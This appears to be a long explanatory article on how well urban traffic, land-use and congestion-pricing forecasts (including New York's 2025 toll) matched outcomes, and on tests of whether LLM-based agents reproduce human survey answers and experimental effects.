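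In *Traffic Simulations* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google calibrated simulations of the motorways of six US metropolitan areas, hour by hour from 2 pm to 11 pm. For Seattle, they had to estimate a trip table of up to 1,676 numbers for each hour, one for each pair of entry and exit ramps. *An Efficient Simulation-Based Travel Demand Calibration Algorithm for Large-Scale Metropolitan Traffic Models* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) had used vehicle counts in Salt Lake City, but road sensors are sparse, so the 2025 study used travel times along whole routes. Because a single run of a simulation this size can take hours, the researchers used simplified traffic equations to find promising trip tables and ran the full simulation only a few times to correct them.

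On average across the 54 combinations of city and hour, the simulated travel times fitted the real ones 43.5 per cent better than those produced with a standard calibration algorithm. The researchers measured the fit on the same travel times they had calibrated to, so the figure reflects only calibration. They also write that satisfactory performance in every city and hour "remains challenging", and that a continuous range of trip tables would fit equally well. Modellers commonly favour the table closest to an older one, which carries the older table's errors forward. Osorio and Zhang (2025) say in *Urban mobility solutions* that their team is working on measuring this uncertainty so that the simulations can better evaluate policies such as congestion pricing.

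A calibrated model can underestimate change, as Rossi's study for the US Federal Highway Administration found in Baltimore. The city's planners had one version of their four-step model matched to 2000 and a newer one matched to 2008. Rossi ran each version for both years, giving both the same population and job figures. Each showed daily mileage growing by about 5 per cent. But from the older version's 2000 figure to the newer version's 2008 figure, mileage grew by about 10 per cent, from 113.5 million to 124.6 million miles. Each version therefore missed about half the growth. The 10 per cent comes from comparing two models, though both fell short of the traffic counts in their own base years by a similar margin, 8 and 7 per cent.

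Rossi suspects that the adjustments made to fit 2000 compensated for faults that the newer version corrected. Such adjustments can be right for one year and wrong for another. Both versions also used fixed factors to convert daily travel into peak travel, so the modelled share of travel in the peak hardly changed between the two years. A council could not use such a model to predict whether a toll would spread out the rush hour.

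Official practice has nevertheless relied heavily on matching the base year. MWCOG, the Washington region's planning body, cites a federal rule that planners must validate travel models against observed counts for a base year no more than ten years old. The Federal Highway Administration's *Travel Model Validation Practices Peer Exchange White Paper* (2008) records a meeting of public officials, academics and consultants. It cites a review of more than 40 regional agencies, which found few that had tested their models on independent data beyond traffic and passenger counts. The participants thought modellers could manipulate almost any model into meeting a standard for matching counts. They also attributed to many planners and decision-makers the attitude that "a model is validated if it gets the money." The paper recommends testing how a model responds to changes in its inputs, and running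 it for a second year as Rossi later did.

### Letting the city grow

A travel model takes the homes and jobs in each zone as inputs, so it cannot show that a tram line will attract new housing. Land-use models predict where those homes and jobs will be. In UrbanSim, which the planning scholar Paul Waddell developed from the late 1990s, some households and firms decide to move each simulated year. They choose among vacant sites using a logit formula that weighs factors such as price and access to jobs. Developers decide what to build and where based on expected profit, and prices respond. A travel model supplies the journey times. A new tram can then make land near its stops more attractive, so developers build there and the new residents ride the tram.

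Waddell tested UrbanSim by simulating Eugene-Springfield, Oregon, from 1980 to 1994 and comparing the results with what happened. For population, jobs, housing units and land values, the correlation between simulated and observed values was about 0.8 across grid cells 150 metres wide. It was about 0.9 across the larger zones that travel models use, because errors in neighbouring cells partly cancel out.

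These correlations are high, but most of a city is still there 14 years later. If the number of households varied between zones with a standard deviation of 500, and the change over the period had a standard deviation of 100 and was unrelated to the starting size, a forecast of no change would have a correlation of 0.98 with the outcome. The correlations for 1994 therefore show that UrbanSim did not distort the city as it ran, but not that it predicted which districts would grow.

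UrbanSim's *How well do urban models predict the future of cities?* applies a harder test, comparing only the predicted and observed changes between 2010 and 2020. For Kansas City, the correlation between predicted and observed changes in households by census tract was 0.734. This corresponds to about 54 per cent of the variation in growth and would be a strong result for areas so small. However, the figure comes from the company that now sells the software, and doubling every predicted change would leave the correlation the same.

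Other land-use models have done less well. Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT, 2008) published a hindcast in which a statistical model overpredicted vacant and farm land in 2000 by 19 per cent. The model predicted too little housing and put it too close to the centre. A planner using it to decide where to extend roads or sewers would have underestimated the need at the edge of the city.

### What a digital twin adds

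Many cities now commission a *digital twin*, a detailed computer replica of the city that can be updated with real data. Much of what these twins contain is conventional modeling. *Hyperlocal urban NO2 hotspot modeling driven by microscopic traffic data* (2026) describes a twin of Leipzig used to find streets with high levels of nitrogen dioxide. Its trips come from an existing MATSim model, which the researchers refined with the city's map of traffic volumes for 2023. The vehicles are then moved by SUMO, an open-source simulator that models how each car follows others and changes lanes. The researchers correct the flows and speeds with readings from road detectors.

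Such live data help a twin describe the present and perhaps the next hour, which is useful for managing traffic lights or pollution alerts. They help less with predicting the effects of a toll that does not yet exist. Constant correction can also hide a model's faults, because it keeps the twin close to the real traffic even if the rules for how drivers behave are wrong. Three-dimensional detail helps with questions that depend on the shape of buildings, such as shade, noise and the view from a window, and it lets residents see what a proposal would look like, but it does not improve the price coefficient.

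Some evaluations of digital twins test less than they appear to. In *A SUMO-Based Digital Twin for Evaluation of Conventional and Electric Vehicle Networks* (2025), the "physical twin" that stands in for the real road is another SUMO simulation with more complete data. Comparing the two can show how much accuracy the digital twin loses when it has only partial information, but it cannot reveal errors in SUMO's driving rules because both simulations use them.

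A twin is also expensive to build and represents only one city. Kasiński and Szufel (2026), in *Creating Synthetic Road Networks Using Large Language Models*, suggest testing a policy on many artificial cities with similar structure, because a result from a single model may depend on that city's layout. They use a language model to generate the road networks, then compare the road segment lengths with those of a real city. Testing a toll on these cities could show whether it works only with a particular street plan, but they would all share the modeller's assumptions about drivers.

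Digital twins are more reliable for small changes that a city can check quickly. *Simulations illuminate the path to post-event traffic flow* (Li and Arora, 2023) describes how Google and Seattle's transport department simulated the traffic leaving the city's two stadiums. They calibrated the model to past events, tested several diversions in it, and chose two to display on electronic road signs. In the simulation, the two diversions together saved an average of 7 minutes per vehicle at large events if 30 per cent of the traffic followed them. Google says it verified the effect at several events between August and November 2023, but Li and Arora do not report how many minutes the diversions saved on the road.

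## How city forecasts compared with what happened

Seattle could check its stadium diversions within weeks. A new motorway or railway may open ten years after its traffic forecast, and by then few people have a reason to compare the forecast with the actual traffic. Researchers who have done so found that road forecasts often miss by a fifth or more, and that railway forecasts have usually been far too high.

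### Roads and railways

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared the forecasts authorities had when they decided to build with traffic in the first year of operation for 183 road and 27 rail projects in 14 countries. Nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, and on average the lines carried 51 per cent fewer passengers than forecast. Roads carried 9.5 per cent more traffic than forecast on average, but large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in that average. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20 per cent and a quarter by more than 40 per cent.

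Suppose a council has a forecast of 30,000 passengers a day for its tram, and the line needs 20,000 to be worth its cost. If the tram fell short by the average in this sample, it would carry about 14,600. First-year figures can understate later ridership because people take time to change their habits or move house, but the line would still need about 37% more passengers to be worth its cost.

The largest study of road traffic forecasts is *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (Erhardt, Hoque and colleagues, 2020), Report 934 of the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program. It compared forecasts with later traffic counts for 1,291 road projects, mostly American. Traffic was on average 6 per cent below forecast, and the typical error in either direction was 17 per cent. Forecasts were more accurate for busy roads, for roads that opened soon after the forecast, and when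 forecasters used a travel model instead of extending past counts.

The two studies disagree about the direction of the error on roads, and much of the difference comes from when the roads opened. In *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* (2022), Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues found that roads opened between the 1980s and the early 2000s tended to get more traffic than forecast, while later roads tended to get less. Many of the later roads opened into the recession that followed 2008. After adjusting for unemployment, the researchers estimated that traffic would have been 1 per cent above forecast. A planner therefore cannot correct a forecast by subtracting a fixed 6 per cent, because the next error may go the other way.

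They also found that more recent forecasts were more accurate, whereas Flyvbjerg and colleagues had seen no improvement over 30 years. Both findings can be right, because the American data are more recent and consist largely of ordinary road schemes, while the older sample leaned towards big projects and included railways. The evidence of improvement therefore applies to road forecasts, not rail forecasts.

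### Why the forecasts missed

Some errors come from the inputs, such as population, jobs and fuel prices. If a city grows more slowly than expected, even a good model will forecast too much traffic. Erhardt and colleagues examined six projects in depth and found that correct inputs would have removed only part of the error. Bad inputs also cannot easily explain the difference between roads and rail. Forecasters use much the same population figures for both, yet nearly all the rail errors are in the same direction.

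Optimism could explain a one-sided error. Psychologists have shown that people tend to judge their own project by its plan and ignore how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubt that optimism fully explains the error, because honest forecasters should learn from their mistakes, and the forecasts did not improve over 30 years of data.

They suspect deliberate misstatement, especially in rail, where cities compete for national grants and a high forecast helps to win one. People involved in the rail projects named slanted forecasts among the main causes of error, while those involved in road projects mostly blamed uncertainty about trip numbers and land use. The planning scholar Martin Wachs had earlier reported that planners and consultants told him they had altered forecasts under pressure from superiors or clients. These accounts show that the practice exists but not how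 common it is. Robert Bain's *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (2009) found traffic about 23 per cent below forecast on average across more than 100 toll roads. Investors often choose between toll road bidders partly on the traffic they promise, but tolls also make traffic harder to predict, so incentives don't explain the whole gap.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) pointed out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that forecasts for funded projects can be biased even if every forecaster is honest, because choosing the project with the highest forecast tends to select an overestimate. Suppose ten cities propose rail lines that would each carry 10,000 passengers a day, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 3,000. If the government funds the line with the highest forecast, that forecast will on average be about 14,600, and the line will fall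 32 per cent short. A shortfall of 51 per cent would require a standard deviation of about 6,900 passengers, or 69 per cent of the true figure. That is larger than the spread of errors among Flyvbjerg's roads, which was 44 per cent, so selection probably accounts for only part of the rail shortfall.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

Road forecasts mostly extend existing behaviour, but a forecast for a congestion charge has to predict how drivers will respond to something new. Stockholm introduced a charge as a trial from January to July 2006. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed a ring around the inner city, up to 60 kronor a day. The city had aimed to cut traffic across the ring by 10 to 15 per cent, and traffic fell by about 20 per cent.

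In *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (2013), Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues compared the results with the city's travel model. They concluded that the model had predicted the fall in traffic at the bottlenecks, the extra public transport passengers and the effect on ring roads well enough for planners to design the scheme correctly. It also did considerably better than experts relying on their own judgement. (Eliasson had worked on the design and evaluation of the charge, so he was partly judging his own work.)

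The model's main failure was on queues. Time spent queuing on the main roads fell by about a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon, far more than the model predicted. Its route assignment treated each peak as a single block, the weakness described in the previous section. The model predicted the number of cars about right but missed much of the benefit to the people still driving.

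Stockholm provides unusually strong evidence that the charge itself reduced traffic. When the city suspended the charge at the end of July 2006, most of the traffic came back. Traffic fell again when the city reinstated the charge in August 2007.

### What New York forecast

New York's toll on driving into Manhattan is a good test of forecasting because the authorities published their forecasts before it began and kept counting afterwards. On 5 January 2025 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times. Drivers who stay on the riverside highways, FDR Drive and the West Side Highway, do not pay.

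The forecasts came from the Best Practice Model, a travel model of the whole region that the New York Metropolitan Transportation Council, a planning body, developed and maintains (MTA, *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Environmental Assessment*, 2022). The final version of the assessment (2023) compared seven toll scenarios, labelled A to G, with having no toll. Peak charges for cars ranged from $9 to $23. The model predicted that 15 per cent fewer vehicles would enter the zone each day under Scenario A and 20 per cent fewer under Scenario E.

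None of the seven became law. The MTA adopted a $15 toll in March 2024 and estimated in its *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation* (2024) that the toll would reduce the number of vehicles by 17 per cent. The state's governor, Kathy Hochul, then paused the scheme because of its cost to drivers. It returned in November with the toll cut to $9 until the end of 2027, then $12 for three years and $15 from 2031.

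Scenario A is the closest to the scheme that started in 2025, with the same $9 peak toll for cars, but its other terms were mostly harsher. It charged cars $5 overnight, against $2.25 in the real scheme, and at peak times it charged small trucks $18 and large ones $28, against $14.40 and $21.60. It gave no credit to drivers who had already paid a tunnel toll, who now get up to $3 off. It also charged taxis every time they entered, whereas passengers now pay $0.75 or $1.50 a ride. However, the real scheme has a longer weekday peak, at 16 hours instead of 14. Because of these differences, comparing Scenario A's forecasts with the actual results is not a direct test of the model.

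The forecast for the $9 phase itself is a fairer comparison. The MTA published it in November 2024 in *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation 2*, without describing the method. It predicted that 13.4 per cent fewer vehicles would enter the area and that *vehicle miles*, the total distance all vehicles drive there, would fall by 6.4 per cent. The scheme's formal objectives were cuts of at least 10 and 5 per cent respectively.

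### The first ten months

The results come from the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), published that January.

| | Seven scenarios, 2023 | $9 toll, November 2024 | Measured in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering per day | −15.4% to −19.9% | −13.4% | about −11% (January to October) |
| Vehicle miles, in the area the model covered | −7.1% to −9.2% | −6.4% | −5.8% (January to September) |
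| Net revenue | $1.0 to 1.5 billion a year | $0.5 billion a year | $468 million in ten months |

The toll achieved a little over four-fifths of the predicted cut in vehicles and about nine-tenths of the predicted cut in driving. Vehicle miles fell by 5.8 per cent across the area the model covered, which included the riverside highways and the bridges and tunnels into the tolled zone as well as the streets inside it. The MTA's headline figure of 7.1 per cent is larger than the forecast fall, but it covers only the streets inside the zone.

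That figure is uncertain because nobody measures vehicle miles directly. The MTA bought estimates from the data company StreetLight, which has two models that use different location data. For the area in the forecast, one model estimated a fall of 3.2 per cent and the other a fall of 8.4 per cent, and the MTA published the average. The two estimates are further apart than the mildest and harshest scenarios in the forecast. If the first is right, the toll missed its 5 per cent objective, and if the second is right, it did better than the forecast.

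The model clearly overstated the level of traffic. In an appendix to the MTA's June 2024 reevaluation, it has 716,150 vehicles a day entering without a toll, but counts in October 2022 and 2023 were about 640,000. A 13.4 per cent cut from the model's figure would be about 96,000 vehicles a day, and the measured cut was about 72,000. The model was closer on the percentage cut than on the number of vehicles because it overstated traffic both with and without the toll, and much of that error cancelled out in the percentage. A planner could use this model to compare tolls, but not to decide how many lanes a tunnel needs.

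Revenue was on course to exceed the forecast slightly, as one would expect if fewer drivers than predicted stopped coming, because each extra driver pays.

The formal objectives included no target for speed. At peak toll hours, average speeds in the zone and on the riverside highways rose by 4.6 per cent, or only about 0.4 miles an hour, because traffic there moves at 8 or 9 miles an hour. Morning speeds on the bridges and tunnels into the zone rose much more, by 23 per cent on average, and in the Holland Tunnel they rose from 10.8 to 16.2 miles an hour. As in Stockholm, a modest cut in traffic raised speeds most where vehicles had been queuing.

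### Fewer vehicles than when?

All the percentages for entries depend on an estimate of how many vehicles would have entered without the toll. The MTA calls this estimate a baseline, meaning a continuation of past traffic, not the rival forecast that a simulation has to beat.

On the five weekdays of the toll's first week, an average of about 539,000 vehicles a day entered the zone. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling Week One Update* put this 16.0 per cent below the October counts of recent years, 642,000 a day, and 7.5 per cent below a seasonally adjusted estimate of 583,000. Depending on the baseline, the toll had either beaten its forecast or achieved little more than half of it. The adjusted figure is the better one because fewer people drive into Manhattan in January, and the MTA used it for its own summary of the week.

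The later evaluation adjusts every month in this way, using traffic on the bridges and tunnels from 2022 to 2024. By this measure, the reduction was 8 per cent in January and 14 per cent in June and August. But the adjusted estimate of traffic without the toll starts from counts on a single Wednesday in each of two Octobers, both more than a year before the toll. If that estimate is 3 per cent too low, the true reduction is about 14.0 per cent, slightly more than forecast. If it is 3 per cent too high, the reduction is about 8.6 per cent, below the toll's 10 per cent objective.

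The results matched the model only loosely. The model predicted the right direction and came within a few points of the right size, for a policy that no American city had tried. A planner who had assumed no change would have been off by 11 points, and one who had copied Stockholm's 20 per cent would have been off by 9. The measurements are not precise enough to show that the model was accurate to 2 points.

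The forecast for public transport is even harder to judge. The model predicted 1 to 3 per cent more transit journeys to and from the zone, and subway trips into it rose by 9 per cent. The MTA attributes that rise to a recovery that had begun before the toll, and an effect of 1 or 2 per cent would be too small to distinguish from it.

### Side effects that did and did not appear

The environmental assessment's predictions for particular roads were much less accurate than its predictions of the totals. The MTA summarized its monitoring as "fewer adverse effects than predicted", which is good for residents but also means the model was wrong about where problems would occur.

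Trucks were the most contentious case, because people in the Bronx feared that drivers avoiding the toll would bring more diesel fumes to neighbourhoods with high rates of asthma. Under Scenario A, the MTA's planners expected the number of trucks driving through the zone without stopping to fall by 4,645 a day, or 55 per cent. In October 2025 about 23,800 trucks entered the zone each weekday, only about 500 fewer than the estimate for a year earlier. Unless thousands more trucks had started making deliveries in Manhattan, most of the through traffic was still using the zone. The actual truck tolls were lower than in Scenario A, but hardly by enough to explain the difference between the forecast and the result.

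If few trucks diverted to avoid the toll, truck traffic on other routes should have risen little. The MTA had predicted that a $15 toll would add 433 trucks a day to one stretch of the Cross Bronx Expressway, a rise of 2 per cent, and 2,433 a day to the Robert F. Kennedy Bridge, a rise of 16 per cent. Between spring 2024 and spring 2025, truck traffic fell at every highway site where the MTA reported truck counts, including by 4.3 per cent on the Cross Bronx.

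The MTA used the Van Wyck Expressway in Queens as a control because nobody expected the toll to affect it. Trucks there fell by 7.4 per cent. If truck traffic on the Cross Bronx had changed by the same percentage, it would have been about 3 per cent lower than it was. That difference is compatible with the small diversion that the model predicted, but also with no diversion, since most of these counts last about 50 hours and can easily be off by a few per cent. The predicted rise on the Kennedy Bridge was big enough to detect, but the MTA's truck figures are for the nearby Major Deegan Expressway, where trucks fell by 9.2 per cent, and not for the bridge.

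The model also predicted that traffic might get worse on three highway corridors, and it did on one. The model predicted 413 extra vehicles an hour on FDR Drive in the evening peak, and northbound counts were up by 396 in March 2025 and by 266 in April, compared with the previous October. The extra traffic added only 9 seconds to the northbound journey. Planners had expected 8.5 per cent more morning traffic and a four-minute delay on the Long Island Expressway near the Queens-Midtown Tunnel, but volume fell by 3 per cent and the journey got 13 seconds shorter. The model had also predicted about 700 more vehicles an hour at midday on the approach to the George Washington Bridge, but traffic there fell.

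Predictions for single junctions were no better. In 2023 the planners flagged four junctions in Manhattan, and in the 2024 update for the $15 toll they cleared all but the one at East 125th Street. When the MTA checked all four after the toll began, it found a problem only at East 36th Street and Second Avenue, which the update had cleared.

These misses matter because the sponsors relied partly on the model's prediction of more truck traffic when they chose the 13 communities where they committed to spend $100 million on air filters, trees, asthma care and other measures. The communities will get the money whether or not the trucks come, and they already had high pollution and poor health. But a city that wanted to spend money where a toll does harm would need to count trucks before allocating it.

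### The disagreement over air quality

The MTA reported no significant change in air pollution around the region. A month earlier, Fraser, Gao and colleagues (2025) at Cornell University had published a different finding for the toll zone in *A first look into congestion pricing in the United States*. Using data from 42 monitors in and around the city, they estimated that daily peak levels of PM2.5, particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs, were 22 per cent lower there in the first six months than they would have been without the toll.

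The studies measured different things. The MTA's evaluation used the city health department's samplers, which collect air over two weeks and give an average. Between spring 2024 and spring 2025, the average concentration of fine particles fell from 8.2 to 7.8 micrograms per cubic metre inside the zone and rose from 5.6 to 5.9 in the rest of the city. The difference between these changes was not statistically significant, and one season of samples is too little to detect a small improvement. Daily peaks could also fall by more than the average.

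Even so, the change in traffic does not easily explain a 22 per cent fall in particle pollution. Driving inside the zone fell by about 7 per cent, so pollution would have fallen by about 7 per cent if all of Manhattan's particles came from vehicles in proportion to the distance they drove. Much of the pollution actually comes from heating, restaurant kitchens and other regions. Pollution could have fallen further if the dirtiest vehicles had disappeared, but truck entries fell by only about 2 per cent. Smoother traffic might have helped a little. More likely, part of the Cornell estimate reflects weather or some other difference between the two years that the statistical model did not remove.

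The MTA's model predicted that a $15 toll would cut fine particles from traffic by only 0.8 per cent across 12 counties, a change too small for the region's monitors to detect from one year to the next.

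## Checking whether AI agents answer and act like people

A city can't check whether its toll forecast was right until the toll begins. If the city uses AI agents in its simulation, it can test part of the model much sooner by asking the agents and the people they represent the same questions.

The council can compare agents with residents on five things: the average answer, the spread of answers, the differences between groups, the answers of individuals, and how answers change when conditions change. The last matters most, because a policy is a change in conditions. Suppose 70 per cent of residents and 70 per cent of agents oppose a toll. The council then offers to spend the revenue on buses, and opposition falls to 60 per cent among the residents but to 30 per cent among the agents. If the council relies on the agents, it will go ahead with a toll that most residents still oppose, even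 though the agents matched the residents at the start.

Two large studies compared AI agents with the particular people they imitate. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), led by the researcher who built Smallville, recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running national survey of attitudes), took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers built several agents for each person. One received only demographic facts such as age, race and party, and others received the interview transcript, survey answers or both. The researchers have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

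Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins", AI agents modelled on individual people. Their 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions each. The researchers gave those answers to GPT-4.1, then asked both the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

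### Averages and spread

Average answers are the easiest for a simulation to match, especially on questions that pollsters ask often. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested the best system they could build for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. They drew 1,000 simulated adults from US census records, estimated each one's political views from about 15,000 real interviews, and had GPT-5.4 estimate how likely each adult was to give each answer to 16 questions. The simulated poll was about 2 points off on approval of President Trump and on voting intentions for Congress, roughly the gap to expect between two real polls of that size. It was 6.6 points off on average across all 16 questions, and 12.8 points off on a question about recent events in Venezuela.

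The agents did best where party loyalty largely determines people's answers. A question about a toll in one city is probably more like the Venezuela question, since the language model's training text will include little about what the residents think. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The agents all share the mistakes of one language model, so adding more of them doesn't bring in new information the way adding people to a real survey does.

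The Columbia twins' averages typically differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that a survey of about ten real people would be as accurate.

Agents' answers usually vary less than people's. The twins' answers varied less on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that the standard deviation of agents' answers was 70 per cent of the figure for people when the agents had only demographic facts, and 87 per cent when they had both interviews and survey answers.

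If agents vary less than people do, their forecast can be wrong even when their average is right. Suppose the most that drivers would pay to enter the city centre is $6 on average, with a standard deviation of $4. If the amounts follow a bell curve, about 23 per cent of drivers would pay a $9 toll. Among agents with the same average but 70 per cent of the standard deviation, only about 14 per cent would pay it. A council relying on the agents would expect too large a cut in traffic and too little revenue.

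### Differences between groups

Agents given only demographic facts tend towards stereotypes. Among Park and colleagues' real participants, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 among the demographic agents and 0.38 among agents given interviews and survey answers. In a simulated debate about a toll, demographic agents would probably split neatly into left and right, whereas real opposition might come from parents of all parties who drive their children to school.

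Morris and colleagues found the opposite fault in the Verasight agents. Simulated Democrats and Republicans both gave answers too close to an even split. The average error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, about twice the error for the whole population, where errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Because the direction of error can differ between set-ups, modellers cannot apply a standard correction for stereotyping and have to compare each group with real data for the set-up they plan to use.

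A test from November 2026 is more encouraging. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model, small enough to run on a laptop, that predicts how different groups answer opinion surveys. It correctly predicted which way groups differed 84.3 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given a few examples, scored 82.9 and 80.9 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and a conventional statistical model using demographic data scored 76.8 per cent. The AI models therefore improved on the conventional one by 4 to 8 points.

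Accuracy also differs between groups. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Richer data can reduce these differences. In the interview study, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points for agents given demographic data and 2.7 points for agents given interviews and survey answers.

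### Individual answers

Park and colleagues tested individual accuracy by counting how often an agent chose the same answer as its human counterpart on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. They first removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Because people's answers can change, the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, and 79.5 per cent of their answers were the same. Dividing an agent's score by 79.5 adjusts for this inconsistency.

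| Method | Matches the person's answer | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The first version of the study reported an adjusted score of 85 per cent for the interview agents. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this does not mean the agents gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Methods that use no information about the person also get high adjusted scores, such as 75 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that method and people's own consistency an agent closes. The demographic agents close about a twentieth of it, the interview agents half, and the agents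 with both sources two-thirds.

An adjusted score can exceed 100 per cent. Someone who gives one answer 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent will repeat an earlier answer only 68 per cent of the time, but an agent that always gave the person's usual answer would be right 80 per cent of the time.

Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, did as well as the best of these agents. They scored 72.6 per cent using demographics and each person's other survey answers. However, the trees had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question, whereas an agent can answer a question that nobody has asked.

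The Columbia twins did much worse on such new questions. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which measures how well the twins predict who is more likely to do something. The correlation averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for agents given only demographic facts, so 500 answers per person added little. On a separate measure of how close each twin's answer was to its person's, the full twins scored 0.748 and the demographic ones 0.746, which is not a significant difference. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do clearly better.

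The two studies differ partly because they asked about different things. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people also talk about in a two-hour interview. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the survey's questions and give grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The Columbia questions were often about unfamiliar situations. A council that wants agents to predict reactions to a toll should interview people about how they travel and what they can afford, because a life story may not be enough.

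Even good interviews did not help to predict what people did with money. In the interview study's economic games, participants made choices such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with interviews and survey answers missed the real choices by 0.29, demographic agents missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. The agents behaved more like people who maximise their earnings than the participants did. Simulations of tolls, taxes or benefits could make similar errors, though playing a game with a stranger is very different from commuting every day.

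### Responding to a change

Researchers can test how agents respond to a change by repeating a real experiment with simulated participants. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports such a test on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative US samples. Survey experiments typically show different texts to randomly chosen groups, then ask everyone the same questions. The team had GPT-4 answer as simulated Americans in each group and used the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

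The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. Correlations stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so data leakage is unlikely to explain the result. Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but similar to those of expert forecasters.

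But the predicted effects were too large, by about a factor of two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. As with the toll and the tram, an error that was the same for every option would not change the ranking.

The size of the exaggeration varies, so halving every prediction would not correct it. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, demographic agents overestimated the effect by a median factor of 8.2, and agents given interviews and survey answers by 4.9. One experiment had almost no effect on people but a clear effect on the demographic agents.

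Agents are also worse at predicting interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, as when a toll changes the habits only of drivers who live near a bus stop. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions.

Agents that give realistic answers may not respond realistically to a policy. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with data on 59,508 people in 62 countries from an experiment on 11 ways to change climate attitudes and behaviour. Three language models predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action, on scales from 0 to 100. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of two simple statistical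 models, with average errors of 24 to 26 points against 23 to 24. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the statistical models.

Tuning the agents to give more realistic answers made their predictions of an intervention's effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared several prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention, as a modeller without experimental results would have to, and kept the prompt whose answers were closest to the real ones. That prompt increased the error in 8 of 9 cases. For Claude's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8 points to 44.

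Part of the reason is that the models overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between climate beliefs and action was 0.11 in the real data, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the answers generated by one of the models, depending on the prompt. An agent that approves of buses may ride them far more often than a real person with the same opinion. The three models were small and already old in 2026, and the statistical models had been trained on real responses, which a planner would not have for an untried policy. The study therefore supports the claim that realism is a poor test more strongly than the claim that all AI agents predict badly.

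Field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings, are closer to what planners need. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy across 276 of them, with weaker results on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But the experiments came from well-known economics research, so some of the results may have been in the language model's training data.

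Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, largely avoided this problem by using only studies whose results first appeared after each model's training data ended. She gave the models the researchers' plans and asked for the size of each effect, without simulating any people. For 862 effects in 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. GPT-5.1, an older model, had an average squared error of 0.030 on the same papers, so models seem to be improving at this task.

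Her forecasts were also much less exaggerated than the simulated ones. A line fitted through forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that real effects grew in step with the forecasts. This doesn't show that asking a model directly is always better than simulating people, because the experiments and models were different. But it is cheap, and a council should try it before paying for a thousand simulated residents. Most of the studies were randomised trials, and a citywide toll may work differently because its effects depend on how many other people stop driving.

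### How modellers check their agents in practice

Many modellers who build societies of AI agents do not run tests like these. Larooij and Törnberg searched a database of scientific papers in March 2025, found 209 candidates and followed their references. They kept 35 studies in which AI agents interact to imitate human social behaviour. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective judgements. Fourteen mainly checked whether the simulation reproduced a familiar pattern, such as echo chambers on social media. Data leakage can easily spoil this kind of test. Twelve mainly used data from real people.

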